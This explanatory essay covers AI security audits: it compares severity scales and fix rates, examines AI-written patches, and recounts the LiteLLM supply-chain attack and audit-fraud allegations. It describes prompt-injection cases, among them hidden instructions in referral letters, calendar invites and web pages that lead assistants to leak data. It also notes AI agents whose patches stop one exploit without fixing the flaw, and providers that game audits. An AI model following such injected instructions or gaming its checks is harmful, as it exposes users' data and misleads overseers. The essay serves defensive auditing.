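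Microsoft rates flaws in its AI products with labels. Its published table rates a prompt injection by what the attacker achieves. An injection that lets the attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important, one level lower, if it needs some. The hospital's finding would be Important if the patient has to ask about the letter and Critical if the software summarises letters when they arrive.

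The scheme is quick to apply and depends on a question with a factual answer. It avoids the argument about complexity, but only by ignoring reliability, so an attack that works 4% of the time gets the same label as one that always works. Microsoft wrote the table to sort reports about its own products, and a customer with different priorities would need to change it. For a hospital, for example, one missed chemotherapy session may matter more than a leaked address.

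### AIVSS and its ten factors

OWASP, by contrast, has added detail. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS; version 0.8, March 2026) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. This is sensible, because a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor without human approval than in a passive reporting tool.

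The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. For the hospital assistant, a reasonable set of answers is:

| Factor | The hospital assistant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Changes bookings without anyone's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Can write, but only to bookings | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Typed text leads directly to tool calls | 1.0 |
| Context | Uses one patient's record | 0.5 |
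| Non-determinism | Answers vary, within the booking software's limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs show tool calls but not the reasons for them | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers only the current session | 0.5 |
| Changing identity | Acts for whoever has signed in | 0.5 |
| Other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own settings | 0 |

The total, F, is 5.0. If B is the CVSS score, the final score is

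AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

T depends on how mature the attack is. It is 1 for an attack that criminals already use, 0.97 for a working demonstration and 0.5 for a flaw that is only theoretical. M is 1 if the defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

With weak defences, the first auditor's 6.0 becomes 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9 (High), and the second auditor's 9.2 becomes 9.6 (Critical). The gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.7 because the formula moves every score towards 10 and the lower score has further to go. The auditors still disagree about the attack as much as they did before.

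The ten factors also affect the outcome less than their number suggests. From a starting score of 6.0, any total from 2.5 to 7.5 gives a rating of High, so an auditor could change half of the answers in the table and still report the same severity. The method also pushes ratings strongly upwards. Of OWASP's own ten examples, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. This makes the AIVSS ratings less useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

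In the lowest-rated example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS, and OWASP presents the increase as a sign that the agent's abilities, rather than the underlying flaw, cause most of the risk. But OWASP answered the question about user interaction with "active" because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", and that metric concerns people other than the attacker. Correcting the answer to "none" raises the CVSS score to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6, which cuts the increase by more than half, from 5.0 points to 2.3.

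In another example, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. OWASP gives full points for autonomy and tools, but these factors describe the criminal's software, while in most of the other examples they describe the victim's agent. If the designers apply the factors inconsistently, two auditors using them for the first time are unlikely to be more consistent.

The main objection to adding factors is that a more exact score may not be a better measure of harm. A score of 7.9 is more useful than "High" only if higher scores go with greater harm, and adding more questions can't establish that. Someone would have to score many flaws and compare the scores with what attackers later did. AIVSS also gives its ten factors equal weight, so being able to rewrite its own code raises an agent's score as much as having a long memory. OWASP offers no evidence that these add equally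 to the danger.

OWASP acknowledges part of the problem by telling users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It also calls the 0.67 limit on credit for good defences a "provisional anchor" that the designers chose by consensus and that will need calibration with real data. Under the current limit, the first auditor's score would fall only from 7.9 to 5.3 even if the hospital blocked the attack completely in ordinary code. In an earlier draft, version 0.5, OWASP promised version 1.0 "in the near future", so the formula may still change.

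The factors are more useful as a checklist than for calculating a score. OWASP advises that when an agent's abilities account for most of a score, its owner should restrict those abilities instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. The same kind of remedy suits the hospital's assistant, which gets full points in the table for changing bookings without approval. A confirmation screen would address that, whatever the finding's exact score.

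### Rating jailbreaks

Developers of the most capable models have a different problem, because a jailbreak may harm people who have never used the product. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed an industry scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, with levels from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rater considers how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on similar factors.

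On Anthropic's scale, a rating can change even if the model doesn't. One example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, because the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its level is 0. Auditors should therefore date such ratings and repeat them when the available tools improve.

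The hospital's finding would also be at level 0, because a letter that leaks one patient's history does not help anyone write malware. That rating is correct on a scale for cyberattack capability, but copying it into the hospital's list of repairs would be dangerous. A rating of "no jailbreaks above level 1" describes how much a supplier's model might help a hacker, so a buyer cannot use it to judge what the model might do with a patient's record.

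## Whether findings get fixed

Engineers can use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, but many serious findings in AI products stay open. The best figures are in the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) by the Cyentia Institute, a security-research firm. It analysed more than 16,500 penetration tests that the testing company Cobalt had carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test.

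### What the resolution rates measure

Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. That figure describes an organisation in the middle of the range, whereas the 38% pools all the high-risk findings from one type of test, so comparing them doesn't show that companies fix ordinary flaws more than twice as often as AI flaws.

The choice of average can change the fix rate considerably. Suppose nine companies have ten high-risk findings each and fix nine of them, while a tenth company has 200 and fixes 40. The median company has fixed 90%, but the ten companies together have fixed only 121 of 290, or 42%. Fix rates also varied widely between companies in Cobalt's data for the previous year. According to *Beyond the Scan*, SecurityCareers.help's summary of the 2025 edition, more than half of organisations had resolved at least 90% of their serious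 findings, but 15% had resolved 10% or less.

A fairer comparison uses pooled rates for both groups. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) gives fix rates of 69% for serious findings from all tests and 21% for those from AI tests, so there was still a large gap that year.

The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging. Cobalt's AI test results go back to 2022, so the newer figure, which covers five years, probably includes most of the tests counted in the older one. If so, clients must have either gone back and fixed old findings or fixed well over 38% of the new ones.

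All these figures come from one seller's customers, who cared enough about security to pay for a test. Cobalt may record a finding as resolved after a successful retest or only on the client's word. The AI figures also mix flaws in models with ordinary bugs. According to SecurityCareers.help, 19.4% of language-model findings in the 2025 data were insecure output handling, in which an application uses the model's answer without checking it first. An engineer can fix that in code. Prompt injection made up only 9.7%. The resolution rate for flaws in the models themselves is probably lower than 38%, because the ordinary bugs are easier to fix.

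### Half-lives

A company can report a short average repair time while leaving most of its findings open, because the average covers only repaired findings. Half-life, which Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* defines as the number of days needed to fix half of all findings, avoids this problem because it includes findings that are still open. For high-risk findings, the best tenth of organisations had a half-life of 10 days and the worst tenth 249 days.

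If engineers fix findings at a constant rate, the share still open after *t* days, with a half-life of *h* days, is

(1/2)^(t/h)

At a half-life of 10 days, 1 in 512 findings is still open after 90 days (nine half-lives). The table also includes the 104-day half-life that SecurityCareers.help gives for all serious findings in the 2025 data.

| Half-life | Open after 30 days | Open after 90 days | Open after a year |
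|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12.5% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 104 days | 82% | 55% | 9% |
| 249 days | 92% | 78% | 36% |

In practice, engineers do not fix findings at a constant rate. With a constant half-life of 104 days, only 9% of serious findings would still be open after a year, but 31% of those in the 2025 data, which covered ten years, were unresolved. Some of these must have been recent. The rest suggest that engineers fix the easy findings quickly and leave the others unfixed.

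AI findings show this pattern most clearly. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* found that clients had left 79% of serious language-model findings unresolved. The report also gives an average resolution time of 19 days, but that covers only the findings clients fixed. If all the findings were being fixed at a constant rate with that average, less than 1% would still be open after 90 days. With most still unresolved, the findings have not reached their half-life, so a buyer who hears "19 days" should ask how many findings the average leaves out.

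Cobalt, which sells continuous testing, says that organisations with a continuous testing programme fix 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. Continuous testing may help by getting engineers used to handling findings. But companies that choose it may already have had bigger security teams and managers more willing to act on findings.

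### Who thinks the deadlines are met

Many companies use a service-level agreement to set deadlines for fixing findings. Cobalt commissioned a survey of 450 security professionals, half of them leaders and half practitioners. Of the senior executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) adds that 77% of practitioners called meeting the deadlines a struggle, compared with 37% of executives.

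The test records support the practitioners. The median organisation took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many organisations aim for seven. The survey and the tests cover different groups of people, so this does not prove that any particular executive was wrong. An auditor checking whether a client meets its deadlines should still take the dates from the engineers' work-tracking system, not from a manager.

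### Figures from government auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and does not sell penetration tests. In June 2024, it reported that agencies had not yet implemented 567 (35%) of the 1,610 public cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010. GAO's auditors decide whether an agency has implemented a recommendation, so an agency cannot improve the figure just by marking an item as done.

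GAO's figure is close to the 31% of serious findings that Cobalt's clients had left open in the 2025 data. This may be a coincidence, because GAO's recommendations often concern plans, staffing and policy, and some were only months old. GAO's figure shows that a finding can stay unfixed even after it is published and an independent auditor follows it up, but it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can repair a model.

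AI suppliers also leave flaws in ordinary software unfixed. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company Black Kite found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies. A company with one such vulnerability counts the same in that figure as a company with a hundred.

### Why flaws in a model stay open

Developers generally know how to fix an ordinary injection flaw, in which a program runs a user's text as a command. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com says that developers often have no established fix for a prompt injection, so they hesitate even when the severity rating is clear. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks adds that engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams often share responsibility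 for an AI product, which slows repairs.

The hospital's finding shows how hard a flaw can be to fix. A hidden instruction in a referral letter makes release 3.2 copy a patient's medical history into a booking in 4% of attempts, and no supplier offers a patch. The contractor could retrain the model on examples of similar letters, but that costs money. The new model might also have new faults, such as ignoring genuine requests from doctors, so the hospital would have to repeat its other tests.

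A filter takes less work. The hospital could set one up in an afternoon to block any letter containing the auditor's wording. An attacker could then reword the sentence or translate it into Welsh. Blocking the reported example is useful in an emergency, but it leaves the model just as likely to follow any instruction that gets past the filter.

The hospital could also require the patient to confirm every booking, or stop emailing the notes field to outside practices. These changes limit the harm without altering the model, and they are often the most reliable remedy. They are also less convenient, so the people who run the appointments desk may object. A finding can stay open for months while two departments argue about it.

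If the hospital rented its model from a supplier, it might be unable to retrain it. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low resolution rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix. This is probably part of the explanation. But customers can fix insecure output handling, which accounted for about twice as many findings as prompt injection in the 2025 data, so suppliers are not to blame for every unfixed finding. Ollmann advises customers to restrict a model's access to data instead of waiting for its supplier to fix the problem.

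### How suppliers have responded

A supplier may decide that the reported behaviour is not a security flaw. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that attackers could hide instructions to its Gemini assistant in invisible characters, for instance in a calendar invitation. Google replied that it would take no action because it considered the problem social engineering, which relies on tricking the user. FireTail found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted the same attack, so a defence was evidently possible.

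A supplier may also change its mind about whether a finding is in scope. In October 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a hidden instruction could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, then said this had been a mistake and such leaks were in scope. The route was still open in January 2026, when the security company PromptArmor used it to take files through Cowork, a new Anthropic product.

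Other suppliers fix flaws quickly but disclose little about them. Microsoft fixed the gap in Copilot's audit log without issuing a CVE number, so a customer who relied on lists of published flaws would not have known that some of the customer's own log entries might be missing. An auditor should therefore ask a supplier for its private list of reported flaws as well as its public one, and check how it handled each report.

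### What "closed" can mean

Suppose the hospital's engineers have worked through the 20 findings from the audit, and their list now looks like this:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Engineers made a fix, and the auditor retested it | 9 |
| Engineers say they made a fix | 4 |
| A manager accepted the risk | 3 |
| The hospital passed the finding to a supplier | 2 |
| Nobody has dealt with it | 2 |

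A manager could truthfully report that the hospital has closed 18 of 20 findings (90%), even though the auditor can confirm only nine fixes (45%). Accepting a risk can be sensible, for instance if the fix would cost more than the harm, but an attacker could still use the flaw. Resolution rates from two companies are comparable only if both count these cases the same way.

Even a retest can come too early or cover too little. Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's Comet, told Perplexity on 25 July 2025 that instructions on a web page could hijack Comet's assistant. Perplexity made a fix two days later, but Brave found on 28 July that it was incomplete. On 13 August Brave's tests suggested that the flaw was gone. After publishing its account on 20 August, Brave tested again and found that this kind of attack still worked. Someone who read Perplexity's list of closed findings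 on 14 August would have been misled, even though both companies had acted in good faith.

### Patches written by AI

AI has made it easier to find flaws than to fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in software. In June, Schneier (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026) noted that the project was finding many flaws but that almost none had been patched. He also distrusted the data because Anthropic had not released the details.

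Developers increasingly ask AI to write the repairs too. Studies of these repairs cover ordinary software, but they are useful here because they measure how often a repair stops the reported attack without removing the flaw.

The most widely reported study is 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recent flaws in programs such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program normally behaved. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both.

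The 26% figure depends heavily on the test's design. The researchers chose only complex flaws and deliberately gave the models a mixture of correct and incorrect guidance. The clean-fix rate was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance, so a different mixture would have changed the overall figure.

The grading was also weak. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models graded their own patches and each other's. According to flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time.

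Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading, and Wheeler (2026) summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. But it acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair, so 86% greatly overstates the share of flaws the models fixed.

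Both companies have a stake in the argument. 1Password used the study to launch a research unit. Trail of Bits is a partner in an OpenAI project to find and repair flaws in open-source software (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the 1Password paper had criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, found arithmetic errors and missing references in the 1Password paper and called for a correction or retraction (*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, 2026). In October, 1Password acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do. For these six flaws, the success rate under good conditions is probably between 26% and 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

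*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. The top three agents stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried related exploits, the agents' success rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked that the program still worked on harmless inputs, the rates fell to about half. These tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lay away from the point where the program crashed.

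In one of their examples, taken from an existing set of tasks, an AI agent stopped a reported crash without fixing its cause. A program that runs Ruby code crashed because its compiler had packed a list of values incorrectly. The agent added a check where the crash occurred but left the compiler unchanged. The compiler went on packing lists incorrectly, so a similar command still crashed the program, and some harmless commands silently gave wrong answers.

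Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, judged AI-written patches for 112 historical bugs using tests the developers wrote when they fixed each bug. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that patches from the newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. Some patches that failed these tests may have been safe but worked differently from what the developers intended. Le and colleagues describe a possible patch to PHP that rejects unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept. They consider a patch that stops the exploit but breaks a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

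AI systems are quickly getting better at patching security flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of correct patches on the same 63 flaws rose from about 52% with a 2025 system to about 71% with the best setups in early 2026. A client should still treat an AI-written patch as a proposal until someone has tested it.

### Retesting a fix to a model

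Le and colleagues check a software patch in four steps. They rebuild the program, run the original exploit ten times, run the program's existing tests, and then run the developers' new tests. Most of this also applies to a model, but running the attack ten times is far too few when it originally worked only 4% of the time.

Suppose the hospital says it has fixed the finding, and the auditor sends the original letter 30 times without success. If the attack still worked 4% of the time, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.96^30, or 29%. The auditor would need 74 failures in a row to bring this chance below 5%, and about 300 to support the hospital's claim that the attack works fewer than 1 in 100 times. A partial improvement is even harder to confirm. If the attack worked 12 times in 300 before the fix and six times in 300 afterwards, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

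The auditor should also write new letters. At least one tester should know exactly how the fix works and try to get around it, because published defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. The testers should then try other routes to the same harm. *SecProbe* (2026) describes software repairs that protected one path and left another open, or that corrected how a program handled an input but not who was allowed to use it. At the hospital, the same instruction might arrive in an uploaded photograph of a letter, or make the assistant cancel a booking instead of adding one.

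The auditor must also check that the assistant still does its job, because a filter that rejected every referral letter would stop the attack. If the auditor submits 200 ordinary letters and the filter blocks none, the true rate of wrongly blocked letters could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that receives 400 letters a day might have six wrongly blocked, and some of the patients they refer could be seriously ill.

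The retest must cover the whole release that patients use, including the system prompt, the filter and the tool permissions. If the contractor has retrained the model, the auditor should also repeat the tests for the other 19 findings, because retraining may have reopened one of them.

If the hospital has instead added a confirmation screen, the model may follow the hidden instruction as often as before. The auditor should test the screen, including whether patients notice a medical history in the notes before they press the button. The report should record that the hospital has limited the harm but that the model still follows the instruction hidden in the letter. Otherwise, someone may later remove the screen to make booking faster without knowing that it was the fix.

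## Why a certificate or a passed audit can mislead

Most people who rely on an audit see only its result, often as a badge on a supplier's website. The badge can mislead them even when the tests are well designed. LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, was advertising two such credentials in March 2026 when criminals published versions of it that stole passwords.

### The malicious releases of LiteLLM

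LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets developers use more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers install it from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, roughly 15 to 20 million times a week. According to TechInformed, the company's website described it as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say they believe attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, and it ran one of the malicious releases that the attackers had published on 19 March. Every step in the build system shared the same stored passwords, so the scanner could read the key for publishing to PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used that key to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

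Both versions sent cloud passwords, database passwords and other secrets to the attackers. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, but 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, including during installation. A bug in 1.82.8 made it launch copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how people noticed it.

Accounts differ on how long the files were available:

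| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the most reliable account, because PyPI runs the site and removed the files. PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which does not fit a removal after 40 or 46 minutes. FutureSearch counted downloads only within its shorter window, so we would expect its total to be lower. A company checking whether it was affected should use the longest window. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advises users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload.

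Anyone who had installed or updated LiteLLM from PyPI that morning without specifying a safe version was at risk. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy) were not affected. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other software installs it automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. That figure measures exposure, and many of those packages may have had no new installations during that time.

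Nobody has a firm count of the victims. Automated systems can install the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads could come from far fewer organisations. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports a police estimate of more than 1,000 organisations for the hacking group's whole campaign, which included Trivy and other tools. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary, gives a figure of more than 2,500 for LiteLLM alone. Strike Graph's *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain* reports that extortionists claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from one victim, the AI company Mercor, including video interviews and identity documents. In August, Australian police charged two men in Perth over their alleged role in the campaign.

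### The allegations against Delve

Two days after the attack, TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had obtained its compliance credentials with the help of Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. Days before the attack, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) had accused the start-up of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver is a pseudonym for someone who claimed to work for one of those clients and to have compared notes with others.

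DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions. The audit firms then allegedly signed without checking. A client's public security page allegedly listed safeguards before the client had done any work. Much of the case rests on leaked reports. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) summarises the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

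Delve denies this. It said on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that clients may use their own auditor. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve compared itself to tax-preparation software. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then Delve had offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which Delve described as parting ways.

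The allegations were still unproven in late May, when Chio wrote about them. Small companies often use the same cloud services and adopt the same template policies, so similar wording does not prove fraud. Identical test results or descriptions of supposedly different systems would be much harder to explain innocently. The allegations also do not show that LiteLLM's own audit was false. On 30 March, LiteLLM said it would seek both credentials again with Vanta, a different compliance company, and with independent auditors.

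### What a genuine audit would have covered

Suppose LiteLLM's SOC 2 audit was sound. The auditor might have picked 25 past releases and found that an authorised person had approved each one. The attackers then bypassed the approval process by uploading version 1.82.7 with a stolen key. The auditor's opinion about the earlier period would still have been correct, but it would have given no evidence about the release a customer installed on 24 March.

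The Delve affair and the LiteLLM attack therefore raise separate questions. A buyer worried about fake audits can ask the audit firm to confirm that it issued the report and check that the firm is licensed. Neither step would have protected anyone from the malicious LiteLLM releases.

A SOC 2 audit is still relevant to an attack like this because, as TechCrunch points out, SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on outside software. A careful auditor could have asked why a scanner had access to the publishing key, or why LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of the scanner. Fixing either problem might have stopped the attack. But an auditor who checked only that the company had a policy on outside software, and that staff had read it, would probably have missed both.

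Evidence about a particular release has to come from checks on that release. Neither malicious version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, so an automatic comparison could have exposed them. LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images. Customers can also wait before installing new releases. A three-day delay, the example PyPI gives, would have protected them here because the malicious files were gone within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception because delaying them leaves known flaws unpatched.

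### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports serious failures may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. This can affect the results even without bribery, because clients who want an easy pass will look for auditors known to give one. The people who depend on the report, such as the client's customers, have no contract with the auditor and rarely see the evidence.

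Compliance software adds another commercial relationship. If a platform refers hundreds of clients to the same audit firm, the firm could lose all of them by being strict. The platform also competes on speed and price. DeepDelver describes a SOC 2 quote that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. This is one client's account, but any buyer can do the same calculation for their own quote.

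The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

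Under the new system, a plant could no longer choose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditor had nothing to gain by pleasing the plant. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the measurements, a step called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

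The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Accurate reports had consequences because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

The Gujarat experiment shows that honest reporting can depend heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. That problem is not specific to pollution, so security auditing is unlikely to be immune. But the experiment does not show that SOC 2 auditors lie as often as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. It also does not show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

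Back-checks would be the easiest reform to copy for control audits. Someone could take a random fifth of an auditor's recorded checks and repeat them, for example by confirming that a manager really did review the access list in March. If an auditor had invented ten checks and each one had a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance of exposing at least one would be

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

provided that repeating an invented check always exposes it. Penetration tests and model tests are harder to check this way. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but the two competent teams that audited WhatsApp's AI service produced different lists of findings. A second team that finds a new flaw has not shown that the first team was dishonest. Planted flaws would give a fairer check, because the organiser knows what the auditor should have found.

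Random assignment and central payment need an organisation to run them. Gujarat had a regulator that already required the audits, while SOC 2 is voluntary. An insurer or a group of large customers could fill that role, but would have to assign auditors to systems the auditors understand. A single buyer can adopt part of the idea immediately by hiring the auditor itself. If the hypothetical hospital hired an auditor to examine its fine-tuning contractor, that auditor would have less reason to please the contractor than one the contractor paid.

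### The accounting profession's response

The AICPA, the accountants' institute that sets the SOC 2 criteria, has tightened its checks on accounting firms. These firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes guidance issued in May. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, said some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" and not applying enough judgment of their own.

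The guidance warns reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a report can look reasonable until the reviewer sees the same risk assessment in another client's report. If an audit seems implausibly quick, or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select about five audits led by different partners and compare them with one another and with audits from earlier years. If they find identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, they will probably conclude that the audits do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its completed work. From June, the institute's staff also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

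This is a sensible response to copied reports, but a firm could evade it by varying the wording, which a language model can do in minutes. Reviewers therefore also need to look at the underlying evidence. Peer review takes place after customers have relied on the reports, and under the guidance the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The guidance also does not apply to the bodies that issue ISO certificates.

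Buyers can make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. The hospital could ask its contractor for two consecutive SOC 2 reports. If the contractor moved to a new cloud provider between the two reports but the system description didn't change, the hospital should ask the auditor why.

### Passing the test without having the property

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the provider knows what the test will contain. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for fraudulent advertisements. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches and removed the advertisements that came up. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better than it would have looked to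 its users.

Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a dishonest provider has to change. Their example is a fairness audit, in which the auditor compares how often a classifier gives a favourable answer to two groups. If *d* is the true gap, *ε* the largest gap allowed and *n* the number of people in the smaller group, the provider must change at least

(|d| − ε) × n

answers. Suppose the auditor submits 400 cases, 200 from each group, and the classifier exceeds the allowed gap by one percentage point. The provider then needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

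An auditor can include some check questions, to which the auditor already knows how the real service responds. If the provider changes *m* of *N* answers and cannot recognise the *k* check questions, the chance of detecting the change is

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

With two changed answers out of 400 and 20 check questions, that chance is only 9.5%.

The proposed remedy is to hide the real test inside a much larger one. The provider has to answer every question in the larger set and commit to those answers. The auditor then collects a secret selection of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading part of a database without revealing which part. If the larger set contains 8,000 cases, half from each group, the provider has to change at least 40 answers to hide the same gap across the whole set. This takes more effort and gives the auditor more chances to find a false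 answer.

The method does not transfer easily to prompt injection. A letter with a hidden instruction usually looks different from an ordinary letter, so a provider could recognise the attacks without knowing which ones the auditor would count. The hospital's auditor would do better to send the letters through normal channels, from accounts the contractor does not know about.

A provider can also fit the model to the audit data before the audit begins. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues examined schemes for certifying a secret model. The provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model scores well on the audit data without revealing the model. It also publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one model and lets customers verify that they are getting that model. The proof and commitment can both work as designed and the certificate can still mislead if the provider saw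 the audit data before committing to the model. In one experiment, a model certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source.

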